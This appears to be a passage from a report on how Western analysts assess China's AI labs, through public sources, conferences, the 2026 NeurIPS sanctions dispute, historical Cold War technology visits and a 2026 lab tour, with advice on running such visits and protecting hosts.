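Job postings show what skills a company wants but not how many chips it has or how it uses them. Wu and colleagues also found nothing about computing rented abroad, which matters in Washington because it is a way around export controls. DeepSeek had only 47 openings, too few to support firm conclusions about its strategy.

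### Company accounts and data centres

Some of what a visitor might ask a lab's staff is already in its financial reports. About 70 percent of MiniMax's revenue in 2025 came from products for individual consumers, such as an app for chatting with AI companions, according to Wu and colleagues. Z.ai earned 73.7 percent of its revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax made 73 percent of its sales outside China, compared with 9.8 percent for Z.ai. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance are private companies and publish no comparable accounts.

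Analysts can estimate the capacity of a data centre from its cooling equipment. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. One zone has few cooling towers, so its buildings probably do not hold AI chips, which run much hotter than ordinary servers. The other two zones together have four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment. From the type, size and number of cooling units, Cottier and Bye estimated these buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers.

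Three of the four appeared to be running. In some images, water vapour hung above a cooling tower, and in others the fans had coloured smears around them, a sign that they were turning when the satellite passed over. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were available as each building opened. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, the basis for the estimate of 81,000 H100 equivalents. Horinger therefore has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so the true share could be anywhere from 3 to 12 percent, even if the figure for Colossus 2 is exact.

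The 7 percent figure compares two sites, not two countries. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and estimated national capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 for the United States. That is about 43 percent of the US total, though it probably overstates China's position in AI because the count includes data centres that do no AI work. They also found that published estimates of China's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

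Satellite images rarely show who uses a data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal whose work runs there or what share of the machines each customer has. DeepSeek, for example, has advertised for data-centre staff in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has a campus at Horinger. But the region has other large data centres, and there is no public evidence that DeepSeek uses Huawei's.

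### The language gap

Much of this material is in Chinese. It is hard to find figures on how many Western AI analysts can read it, so the evidence for a language gap is indirect. Wu and colleagues write that Western observers usually rely on technical papers and posts about Chinese AI on X, and that few had looked at job advertisements. Hugging Face found that some labs had disclosed their training hardware only in Chinese-language announcements. Everlyn and colleagues give the language of the primary sources as one reason the growth of Chinese data centres went largely unmeasured abroad.

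An evaluator who tests a model only in English can miss censorship in other languages. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

Chinese readers get some American analysis in translation. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), published on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), is a Chinese version of a report on China's AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with an introduction that urges readers to treat it critically. One example isn't enough to tell which side reads more of the other's work. Translation software has also made Chinese documents much easier to read, though analysts still have to know they exist. Anyone judging what a visit added should check the Chinese sources first, because a visitor can easily report as inside information something the company announced in Chinese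 months earlier.

### What only a person can tell you

In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, privately answered questions from potential investors for nearly four hours. A transcript leaked in July, but DeepSeek did not confirm that it was genuine (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). If it is genuine, it shows what a frank conversation can add to public sources.

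The Chinese news site iFeng published highlights from a DeepSeek financing meeting as *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. The company tries to assign no more than half of each employee's time and lets people pursue their own ideas in the rest. It will not work on video generation, because Liang thinks that has no bearing on how intelligent models can become. He believes the next big problem is getting models to keep learning after their training ends.

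Even a candid insider can be wrong or have a motive. Liang variously said that China was six to twelve months, twelve to eighteen months and two years behind the United States, while CAISI's tests of the previous month suggested eight months. He was asking investors for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to emphasize the chip shortage. He also said that training a model as large as the biggest in the world would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s. From public specifications and reported results, Cunningham judged that four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip is a fair ratio for running models, but that training needs eight to ten. At that training ratio, Liang would need 400,000 to 500,000 Huawei chips.

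Such frankness seldom becomes public, and it can be costly when it does. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Liang suspended a funding round after the leak. The round would have valued DeepSeek at about $71 billion.

Failed experiments are especially hard to learn about from outside, because labs mostly write papers about methods that worked. DeepSeek's paper on R1 was a partial exception, as it included a short passage on two methods that failed. Sharing a list of failed methods would also be technology transfer, since any other lab could use it. Without talking to someone, outsiders also struggle to find out how a lab divides its chips, what its staff believe and what its leaders intend.

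| Question | Best public source | What that source leaves out | Needs a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is a released model? | Independent tests, including private questions | Models still inside the lab | No |
| How did the lab build it? | Technical papers | Practical know-how and often the hardware | Partly |
| Which chips does the lab use? | Job advertisements, Chinese-language announcements | How many, and for what | Partly |
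| How large is a data centre? | Satellite images | Who uses it, and how much of it | Partly |
| How does the company make money? | Financial reports | Companies that have not listed their shares | Only for private companies |
| Whom does the lab hire? | Job advertisements | Who does the most important research | Partly |
| How does the lab split its chips and staff time? | Rough estimates of single training runs | Nearly everything else | Yes |
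| Which approaches failed? | Occasional remarks in papers | Most failures | Yes |
| What do staff believe, including about safety? | Interviews and social media posts | What people won't write under their own names | Yes |
| What do leaders intend? | Speeches, interviews, job advertisements | Plans they have not announced, and how firmly they hold the public ones | Yes |

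## What conferences show, and who is missing from them

A conference is the easiest place to ask questions that can't be answered from public sources. Participants don't have to negotiate an itinerary, and they can put the same question to people from ten organisations in a day.

The papers are usually online by the time a meeting starts, and their author lists show who works with whom. Moonshot, for example, has co-written a paper with Tsinghua University, as Xu mentions in Interconnected. Asking a few questions at a poster often reveals who had the idea, which an author list can't show.

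Han Xiaoguang, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, recently questioned an undergraduate who wanted to join his group. The student was first author of a paper submitted to ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, but could not clearly explain what problem it addressed or what was new in it. A doctoral student had supplied the idea, and the undergraduate had run the experiments in two months. An analyst counting papers would have counted the student as another capable young researcher in China. 侯 (2026) tells the story in *100多位高校教师倡议“慢科研”，学生们反问：“我慢得下来吗？”* to explain why Han and more than 100 other academics asked universities in October to stop choosing graduate students by their number of papers.

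Participants can also see which problems attract students, but they need to ask why, because a topic may be popular only because it is quick to publish on. Han's applicant was in a hurry because classmates had already submitted many papers, and because of a rumour that doctoral programmes in Hong Kong wanted three papers at top venues.

Speakers reveal something by what they decline to discuss. Coriden's committee learned from Moscow's refusals which Soviet sites were sensitive, and a speaker who explains a training method in detail but won't name the chips gives a similar clue. The clue is weak, because the speaker may not know which chips were used.

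Conferences are a poor source of new technical ideas. Papers for the December 2026 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest academic AI conference, were due in May. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, so the papers presented in Sydney describe work from before K3 came out. This delay had discouraged some of the lab staff Xu met, but it matters less to someone who wants to know about people and organisations, which change more slowly than algorithms.

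### Reading the Shanghai conference

The World AI Conference, held in Shanghai each July, is a trade fair and diplomatic event, so peer review doesn't delay what is shown there. But most people on the exhibition floor are selling something. Xi Jinping gave the keynote for the first time in 2026. The Asia Society published accounts by Alvin Wang Graylin, Paul Triolo and Ran Guo, who attended, and by Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and focused on Xi's speech.

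Graylin found that Chinese labs still wanted more of the best chips but had organised their work around the shortage. Users of Huawei's AI chips repeatedly told him the chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one called them "less than H100", an Nvidia chip from 2022. He concluded that the labs still trained their best models largely on Nvidia's much newer Blackwell chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. Labs that use Chinese chips also have to spend engineers' time adapting each model to them.

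Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which compensates for its weaker chips by linking up to 8,192 Ascend 950s so that they behave like one large computer. A Huawei engineer took Triolo through the design. Triolo thought it would suit both training and heavy use of finished models, and might be a "game changer" once leading developers had tested it. Graylin thought it was an expensive but workable way to train models, and much less effective at cutting the cost of running them. They may both be right, since a system can handle a great deal of traffic and still be expensive for each answer. Nobody at the conference could settle the question, because Huawei did not plan to have the full system ready until the last quarter of the year.

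Triolo expected the first users to be Huawei itself, telecoms companies and state-backed cloud services. He thought that if Moonshot could get thousands of Blackwell chips, it would keep pre-training its main models on them and gradually move other work to Huawei's chips. If Moonshot moved its pre-training as well, that would suggest either that Huawei's system works well or that Nvidia chips have become too hard to get.

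Several other Chinese chipmakers, including Moore Threads and Biren, displayed clusters labelled "ready" for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. The label does not by itself show a partnership, because a chipmaker can adapt an open-weight model to its hardware without the lab's help. Triolo also cautioned that the displays did not mean all the labs were training on Chinese hardware.

The observers differed more on whether Chinese labs would keep releasing their models. Lab leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop, and said Alibaba had kept some models closed for business reasons. Yet Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin thought the labs might not have been told, officials might still be arguing, or the planned restriction might be narrower than a ban on open weights.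 He suspected the labs' commitment to openness was less durable than they believed. Loke took Xi's speech as a long-term commitment to openness and thought a blanket ban was unlikely.

Other evidence also supports Graylin's view that commercial motives matter most. On his tour that spring, Xu found the labs already beginning to disagree about whether to release models with more than a trillion parameters. Some thought releasing them was a waste, since hardly anyone can run so large a model on their own machine, and preferred to charge for access. Outsiders can learn little from a speech by Xi about what a company short of revenue will do.

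The observers could check what was in front of them. Graylin noted that the number of models on show had fallen dramatically from more than 100 a year earlier. Guo visited a "trusted data space", where companies can build products from one another's data without seeing it, and found something like an ordinary computer room. He learned that companies were reluctant to put their most important data there. But he and his colleagues had to rely on what people told them about the chips rented abroad, and on one firm's statement that it had free access to data on some 300 million patients a year.

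Many of these people had a reason to stress the chip shortage. Their most frequent request was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its restriction lists, and several argued that labs with more chips would do more safety testing. Their low opinion of Huawei's chips is still believable because Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from outside evidence. They did not ask for relief for Huawei, which has accepted that it will stay on the lists. They thought access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was a more realistic request than access to EUV machines, which print the finest features on chips. They guessed that China was about five years from a usable EUV machine of its own.

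### Counting Chinese papers

Paper counts show how much Chinese AI research reaches international conferences. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted in 2025. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), who run AI World, a site that maps AI research, examined the affiliations on every accepted paper and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs. The Wire China reported from their analysis that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers presented and that Tsinghua had replaced Google as the largest contributor.

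At ICLR in April 2026, Chinese institutions had about 40 percent of author affiliations on papers shown as posters and 30 percent on those chosen for talks, while American institutions had about 30 percent and 40 percent, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). Only 4 percent of papers were chosen for talks. Pressure on students to publish probably explains part of China's lead in posters, but its share of talks is still large. These figures exclude work that companies choose not to publish.

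A paper's authors may also be absent from the meeting. Chinese authors submitted the most papers to the August 2026 meeting of IJCAI, another large AI conference, but visa problems kept many of them away, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网. Attendees would have seen less Chinese research than the programme contained.

### The NeurIPS dispute

On 23 March 2026 the San Diego-based foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook for that year's meeting that barred papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database of these institutions, which included dozens of Chinese organisations, such as the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The rule appeared to cover their collaborators as well. It also affected Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

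Within days, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, stopped funding travel to the meeting, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to boycott NeurIPS unless the rule changed. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported on 26 March that senior researchers had resigned from their roles. Scientists elsewhere also objected. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, told The Transmitter that the policy as first written would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

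The foundation reversed its decision four days after publishing the handbook. It had meant to exclude only people and groups on a narrower list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorists. NeurIPS apologised for what it called a miscommunication with its lawyers. The handbook still includes a note that the foundation has to obey US sanctions law.

CAST did not reverse its position. It said it would not count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as academic achievements when assessing scientists, which gave them a reason to stay away that the foundation could not remove. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the NeurIPS review process in earlier years told The Wire China that many of his colleagues would not submit because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different places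 under different constraints.

How many stayed away is still unclear. The meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, with smaller ones in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December, so nobody can count attendance yet, and figures on submissions by country are hard to find. The indirect signs are mixed. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, significantly more than the year before, but a rise in the total could hide a fall from China. According to a 网易 headline, *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), Tie-Yan Liu will be the first invited speaker from a mainland university or research institute, but an invited speaker has much less to fear from CAST than a student who needs papers to get a job.

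Official disapproval does not always seem to deter researchers. Chinese researchers submitted more papers to IJCAI than anyone else even after the China Computer Federation downgraded the conference in its rankings. But a paper at a downgraded conference still earns some credit, whereas CAST proposed giving none for NeurIPS papers.

The list of accepted papers will give the best answer, because anyone can count its affiliations, as Praas and colleagues did for 2025. A fall in the number of Chinese papers would not show that Chinese research has weakened, because the papers may have gone elsewhere.

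### The bubble-memory meeting of 1980

In early 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Carter administration barred scientists from the Soviet Union and its allies from two international conferences in California (Ackland and Atlas, 1982, *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*). One was about magnetic bubble memory, which stores data as tiny magnetised spots that move through a thin film.

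Officials had reason to care about magnetic bubble devices. The National Bureau of Standards, in *Foreign and Domestic Accomplishments in Magnetic Bubble Device Technology* (1977), found that they kept their data without power and resisted shock and radiation, which would have suited them to missiles and satellites. But the devices were slow and sensitive to temperature.

Five days before the meeting, the Commerce Department told its organiser, the American Vacuum Society, that giving technical information to a foreigner inside the United States counted as exporting it. US law now calls this a deemed export. Organisers and participants faced heavy fines and up to ten years in prison. The society withdrew its invitations to scientists from the Soviet Union, Hungary, Poland and China, and made other foreigners sign a promise not to "re-export" what they heard, according to *FBI upsets AVS by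 arresting East German at meeting* (Physics Today, 1984).

The society argued that the exclusion protected very little. Companies rarely described their manufacturing methods at conferences, to keep competitors from learning them, and any other useful information was already in print or soon would be. The Bureau's survey supports this argument, since it relied mainly on published literature and found companies working on similar devices in Japan, Britain, France, the Netherlands and West Germany.

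*Controls on Sensitive Research* records the Defense Department's answer that Soviet institutions told researchers what to collect before sending them to Western conferences. That may well be true, and the Corson panel reported something similar about exchange scientists, but such instructions show only what Moscow hoped to get from the meetings. Three years later the FBI arrested Alfred Zehe, an East German physicist, at another of the society's symposia. The government accused him of handling classified Navy documents, allegedly received in Mexico and elsewhere from a Navy employee who was secretly working with the FBI. Nobody at the symposium could remember whether he had attended any talks.

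Bubble memory failed commercially. It was expensive to make and unreliable, while ordinary storage kept getting cheaper and better, according to EBSCO. Officials in 1980 could not have been sure that it would fail, and a military buyer might have paid extra for its resistance to radiation. Still, the exclusion at best delayed Soviet access to a technology that few people used.

It is harder to say what Washington lost, because nobody knows what the absent scientists would have told their hosts. The Bureau's survey had no chapter on the Soviet Union, so a few days with Soviet specialists might have shown how far Soviet work had advanced. Other organisers followed the precedent, and the National Academies later listed meetings that had been closed to foreigners or limited to American citizens, including a 1984 Palm Springs conference on structures and materials. John Vossen, a past president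 of the vacuum society, had warned in Physics Today in 1981 that if societies had to act as "cops and censors", their meetings would dry up.

The NeurIPS rule would have protected even less, because the papers are free online. It would mainly have kept out papers from companies such as Huawei, whose chips outsiders already find hard to assess. In 1980 Washington feared what the visitors would learn, but Chinese researchers now present much of the work at NeurIPS.

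The foundation's apology has not undone all the damage. Within about two weeks of the dispute, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make their events more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote online that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". If Chinese researchers move their best work to conferences at home, foreigners who want to question them will have to travel to China, and many will need an interpreter.

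## Visiting the labs: a 1959 delegation and a 2026 tour

In the 1950s, Americans who wanted to judge Soviet computers also had to visit them, because little information reached the United States and some of it was misleading. In December 1955 the New York Times announced on its front page that a Soviet "electronic brain" equalled the best in the United States, according to *What Did the Americans Know?*, a survey of how American publications covered Soviet computing.

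American and Soviet computer specialists exchanged visits in the spring of 1959. *Russian Visit to U. S. Computers* (Zaitzeff and Astrahan, 1959) describes the Soviet group's tour and the negotiations that led to the exchange. Eight Americans then spent two weeks in the Soviet Union. Willis Ware, a member of the American group, recalled in *RAND and the Information Evolution* (2008) that a committee of three American engineering and computing societies organised their trip. Ware and another member, Paul Armer, worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. RAND compiled the group's report after the trip.

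### What the 1959 delegation saw

*Soviet Computer Technology—1959* (Ware, 1960) gave the itinerary and described several computing centres, the teaching of computing and the latest circuits, with first-hand information on the BESM, Ural, Strela and Kiev computers. One appendix listed the instructions that two of the Ural machines could carry out, and another analysed some magnetic cores, the tiny rings that stored data in computers of the time. These appendices were probably the most reliable part, because an engineer can measure a core without relying on a host who might exaggerate.

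Twenty years later, Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, still referred readers to the technical description for details of early Soviet machines. The public got a less accurate picture. On 3 December 1959 the New York Times gave Ware's account of the trip five short paragraphs under the headline "Soviet Held Gaining in Computer Design", but the American lead was growing fast, and Goodman calls it overwhelming by the mid-1960s.

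Ware may have been more careful than the headline, but laboratory visitors can easily make this mistake. Soviet engineers were good at designing computers. Their first was working in 1951, two years after the British and one year after the Americans, and by 1961 they had developed almost two dozen digital models. But many of these were single research machines, and Soviet factories had built only a few hundred computers in all. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

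The Soviet Union lacked customers for computers. It had no equivalent of the American salesmen who were already supplying offices with cash registers and punch-card machines, and whose companies later sold them computers. A tour of institutes would not have made this obvious, and the visitors may not have thought to ask, because American computer makers were themselves badly underestimating how many businesses would want their machines.

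The delegation also had little chance of seeing how the Soviet armed forces used computers. A ministry closely tied to defence oversaw most of the development work, and the most important new machine, the M-20, went to the military and to high-priority factories. Goodman thinks the armed forces could have had better computers several years earlier if they had pressed for them, but institute staff were unlikely to tell foreign visitors that they hadn't.

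The Soviet group's tour of the United States does not seem to have closed the gap. American companies had stopped making computers with vacuum tubes by the early 1960s, but the transistor version of the Soviet M-20 did not appear until late 1964. Goodman attributes the delay mostly to Soviet priorities, and notes that Moscow's limits on its citizens' travel kept out technology they could have brought home.

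### What RAND did after the visit

The visit gave RAND a reason to start reading. In 1962 it hired a translator, Wade Holland, and within three years about four people were translating Soviet publications on computing. At first they mainly wanted to know who worked where. They used only open sources, partly to show the CIA that these could be as good as espionage. They also found that Soviet publications sometimes contained deliberate misinformation, according to *What Did the Americans Know?*

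Translations corrected and extended what travellers had learned. *Soviet Cybernetics Technology* (Ware and Holland, 1963) included translated articles on two little-known machines, one from Belarus and one from Czechoslovakia, and an article on the BESM-II that contradicted other sources. RAND later turned the translations into a periodical, which ran until 1974. Some Soviet engineers apparently read it to find out what their own colleagues were doing, though the evidence for this is anecdotal.

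Other Americans made their own visits. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum went to Moscow in 1960 for a congress on automatic control and arranged to see psychologists, physiologists and computer scientists while he was there, as he explained in *Soviet Cybernetics and Computer Sciences, 1960*. An observer with his own itinerary can check a delegation's account better than another of its members can. But when the staff of the trade magazine Datamation toured the Soviet Union a couple of years later, its editor still found the lack of information "appalling".

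### Who went in 2026, and whom they met

The 2026 visitors were a more varied group. Caithrin Rintoul of SAIL Media organised the tour. Nathan Lambert builds language models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and Florian Brand works at Prime Intellect, an AI start-up. Matt White is a technology chief at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Most of the others wrote about AI or China for newsletters, among them Kevin Xu, Afra Wang, Jasmine Sun and the British author of Lingua Sinica's account. Lambert told a reader that about 30 percent of the group spoke Mandarin.

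Xu estimated in Interconnected that the group talked to researchers from about 85 percent of China's leading labs. He met people from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Xiaomi, ByteDance, Ant Group, 01.ai, an institute at Tsinghua University and one smaller project. Itineraries differed within the group. Lambert made six stops in Beijing in 36 hours, while White met the DeepSeek team in both Beijing and Hangzhou but did not list ByteDance among his visits.

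Some hosts received the group in large conference rooms, where Xu felt like a foreign dignitary. Others talked over Domino's pizza, in hotel lobbies or at dinner. White sang karaoke with investors and had coffee with a few DeepSeek staff. According to Lingua Sinica's account, conference rooms were no place to ask about the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI models. But in a late-night conversation, one person said the regulator was largely leaving the labs alone for now.

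### What the visitors found

Several of the visitors were struck by how much of the work students do. When asked why, the labs said that language models are so new that experience in neighbouring fields counts for little, and that universities have too few chips for their best students to test ideas. Xu wrote in Interconnected that professors therefore lend students to the labs, which let them publish jointly with the university. Lambert said that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, offer no internships.

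The labs all wanted more Nvidia chips. Lambert reported in Interconnects that they would plainly buy more if they could, and that they spoke well of Huawei's chips for running finished models. Xu found most labs still using Nvidia chips they had bought before Washington tightened its rules, with some renting more from cloud companies, which is legal. The Asia Society's observers in Shanghai also heard complaints about a shortage of Nvidia chips in July.

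The visitors' most valuable numbers were about how labs divide those chips. The 3:1:1 split among research, pre-training and post-training gives research 60 percent of them. Other labs told the group privately that about half of theirs went to research. Xu's explanation in Interconnected is that a lab that can do only a few large training runs needs many small experiments first, to make the large run more likely to succeed.

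That is plausible, but the numbers don't prove it. Xu gives no equivalent split for an American lab, so a reader can't tell whether Chinese labs are unusual. It is also unclear what the ratio covers, though a follow-up question would have settled this. A lab that sells access to its models needs chips to serve customers, and 3:1:1 leaves none for them, so the labs either left those chips out or counted them under another heading.

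Whether a lab wanted to keep releasing trillion-parameter models depended partly on its finances. Labs with money worries preferred to charge for access, while others, owned by large and profitable companies, thought they had to release a model of that size to be taken seriously. One lab leader told the visitors that open release kept his researchers honest, because the public could check their claims. His researchers were present but did not show whether they agreed. The other labs most feared ByteDance's, which keeps its main model closed.

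White, by contrast, wrote that every lab he visited treated open source as a default rather than a strategic choice. This may be partly because he does not seem to have visited ByteDance. He also works for an organisation that promotes open source, and hosts tend to tell guests what they want to hear. Lambert asked the labs directly why they released their best models, but said he still found it hard to separate self-interest from a real wish to support other developers.

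The visitors learned less about whether anyone uses the models, and the 1959 headline had also missed the question of use. Five Chinese labs released open models in the week around the group's arrival, which was as impressive in its way as two dozen Soviet computers. Beijing wants AI in 70 percent of key sectors by 2027, but one person on the trip estimated that the actual figure was under 10 percent, according to Lingua Sinica. The head of public relations at a Shenzhen company that sells AI toys owned two of the toys and an AI translator, but no other AI products. Lambert was more hopeful. He reported that the labs were debating whether Chinese companies would pay for AI as reluctantly as they pay for software or as readily as they pay for cloud computing, and he thought the second was more likely.

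### How far to trust the findings

The travellers published at least nine articles between them, and Lambert also discussed the trip in an interview for AI Proem, *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*. Agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the writers sat in many of the same meetings and helped one another afterwards. Lingua Sinica's account, for example, thanks Xu for remembering a crucial conversation "far better than I did" and Wang for comments on a draft.

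Suppose a lab is twice as likely to complain about chips if its shortage is severe as if it is mild. One complaint should then move a listener from even odds to two to one that the shortage is severe. Independent complaints from five labs would double the odds five times, to 32 to one, but five visitors' reports of one lab's complaint would leave them at two to one. Five labs that all want Washington to relax its export controls are not fully independent, so the true odds for the chip shortage lie somewhere in between. The case is convincing because evidence from outside China's labs, such as the weakness of Chinese chips, also suggests a severe shortage.

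The hosts also had a commercial interest in the tour. The Beijing News quoted an anonymous source who had met the group and called the exchange a good chance to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. The source hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would notice the models, and thought Chinese labs had more practical experience than their guests. The Lingua Sinica article that reported these comments warned readers that the hosts had been doing their best to impress.

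Publicity distorts some subjects more than others. A lab that wants foreign customers has more reason to present itself as friendly, open and inventive than to make up a 3:1:1 split, which does little for its image.

Lambert wrote in Interconnects that China's labs felt more like an ecosystem than a set of battling tribes, and that he heard nothing but respect for rivals. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied under the article that the tribalism was real, if probably milder than in America, and suggested that Lambert might have missed it "because people did not want to show it to a visitor". Nobody can verify the anonymous comment, but it fits a story White heard on the same trip, about two teams in one company that hid their results from each other while working on the same problem.

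Lambert himself corrected another passage, about why researchers rarely offered opinions on AI's wider effects on society. He had first attributed this to their "extreme humility", but on 7 May he changed the explanation to their upbringing and education in a system that discourages such debate. Visitors who record what people said separately from their guesses about why can correct a mistake like this without starting again.

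Visitors can also draw opposite conclusions from similar sights. White saw about six engineers at their desks in one lab on a holiday weekend and concluded that the reputation for punishing hours was a myth. Xu also saw people working over a national holiday, but he took it as a sign of hardship and guessed that they slept on cots in the office hallway. The cots may instead have been for naps. Zhang Chi, who worked at ByteDance's lab from 2025 to 2026, described a culture of two-hour naps there in Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. His account is a useful check on the tour because he had no part in it and had already left for a university post.

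A visitor's existing beliefs also matter. Lambert had long suspected that Chinese culture suited the country's labs to catching up quickly, and he wrote that the meetings had "crystallized a lot of my beliefs". The meetings may have given him good evidence, but readers can't tell because he did not say beforehand what he would have expected to see if he were wrong.

### How to run a visit

The easiest precaution is for visitors to write down their expectations before the trip, along with the answer that would overturn each one. The entries below are examples of what visitors on the 2026 tour might have written.

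| Question | Expectation before the visit | Answer that should change it | Check that doesn't rely on the hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the lab divide its chips? | Most go to training the next model | Half or more go to research | Size of the final training run, compared with estimates of the lab's chips |
| Will it release its next large model? | Yes | Staff talk about charging for access instead | Whether the weights appear |
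| Could it soon pre-train a large model on Huawei chips? | Not within a year | Engineers describe such a run in detail | Job advertisements, technical papers |
| What do students do? | They help senior staff | They choose experiments and run them | Former interns who now work elsewhere |

Each person on the trip should fill in the sheet separately and write up each meeting before discussing it with the others. Comparing notes helps catch errors, but the accounts are no longer independent afterwards. The 1959 delegation merged eight people's impressions into one report. The 2026 group published separately, so readers could at least see that Xu and White disagreed about working hours and openness.

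Visitors should ask their most important questions in both formal and informal settings. Formal meetings are useful for learning the official position and meeting people with authority, while meals and walks give junior staff a chance to disagree with that position. After the lab leader promised openness in front of his silent team, for example, a visitor should have tried to ask the team again over lunch. Larger groups can split up so that two people hear answers from different staff. Visitors should bring someone who speaks Mandarin well even if the hosts speak English, since researchers who are comfortable discussing training methods in English may not be comfortable discussing their employer in it.

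The visitors should also record what they gave away. On the 2026 tour, the visitors who build models, such as Lambert and Brand, had the most to leak, and Lingua Sinica does not say what passed between them and the lab technicians. Xu at least reported telling his hosts about OpenAI's chips. Model-builders should decide before the trip which subjects are off limits, such as unpublished results or help with a failing training run, and afterwards list what they told their hosts. Readers can then compare what the visitors learned with what they gave away, and the next visitors will know what the hosts have already heard.

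After the trip, someone should do the slower work that RAND took on in the 1960s and check what the hosts claimed against evidence they did not supply, starting with Chinese-language documents, tests of released models and people who have left the labs. Some claims will have no such evidence, and the report should mark those as hearsay and include what future event would confirm or refute them. For example, if a lab says it intends to close its largest models, its next few releases will show whether it does.

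### Protecting hosts who speak frankly

Researchers who answer visitors' questions run more risk than the visitors do. By the time of the tour, Beijing had barred Manus executives from leaving China over the sale of a company. Although that case was not about talking to foreigners, any researcher who followed the news could see that the state was willing to restrict people in the industry. Even ordinary habits could be awkward to admit. White wrote that every researcher he spoke to read X daily, although China blocks it, and other visitors met engineers who built their models with Claude Code, an American programming tool not officially available there.

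Leaving out a person's name often doesn't conceal their identity. The group usually met only a few people at each company, so a remark credited to a company may point to one of three or four employees. White described one dinner companion by how long they had worked at the firm. The story this person told was harmless, but colleagues could probably guess who told it.

Those colleagues are likely to see it, too. A popular Chinese AI news site, 量子位, soon retold Lambert's article, and a commenter on Interconnects then reported that the retelling had "got banned". It isn't clear who removed it or why. Anyone writing in English about a Chinese lab should expect its managers to read a translation within days.

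Xu dealt with this by not naming labs when he reported private remarks and by combining what several people had told him. This protected his hosts, but it also prevents readers from matching the 3:1:1 split to a lab and comparing it with what is known about that lab's chips. As a compromise, a report could give the number of sources, their kind of job and the setting, but leave out the company. For example, "Engineers at two start-ups said this separately, over meals" would tell readers far more than "some labs" without identifying anyone.

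Visitors should agree on these terms before the conversation and keep names out of notes on any phone or laptop they carry. They should also tell hosts if they expect to brief a government. The CIA questioned American scientists who came back from the Soviet Union, and a Chinese researcher today can't know whether a friendly newsletter writer will be questioned in the same way. Some hosts will say less once they know, but a host who finds out later will probably warn colleagues against talking to the next group.

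Xu's group did not press its hosts about smuggled chips because, he wrote, they did not want to be "naughty guests". A better reason was that an honest answer could have put the host in danger. A visitor who avoids a subject for this reason should say so in the report, or readers may assume that the labs had nothing to hide.

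## Joint research and co-authored papers

People who work on a project together see the same data, watch experiments fail and can check a result they doubt, whereas on a visit the hosts decide what to show. They also pick up each other's methods, so joint work carries more risk of technology transfer than a visit does. Joint work is most useful when one side does not believe the other's claim, as happened with Soviet fusion research in 1968.

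### Taking a thermometer to Moscow

Fusion researchers heat a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, and try to hold it with magnets. In August 1968 Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet fusion research, told a conference in Novosibirsk that his T-3 tokamak had reached more than 10 million degrees and stayed there for 10 to 20 thousandths of a second. The machine at Princeton had never passed one million degrees or one thousandth of a second, according to *August 1968*, an account from ITER, the international fusion project in France.

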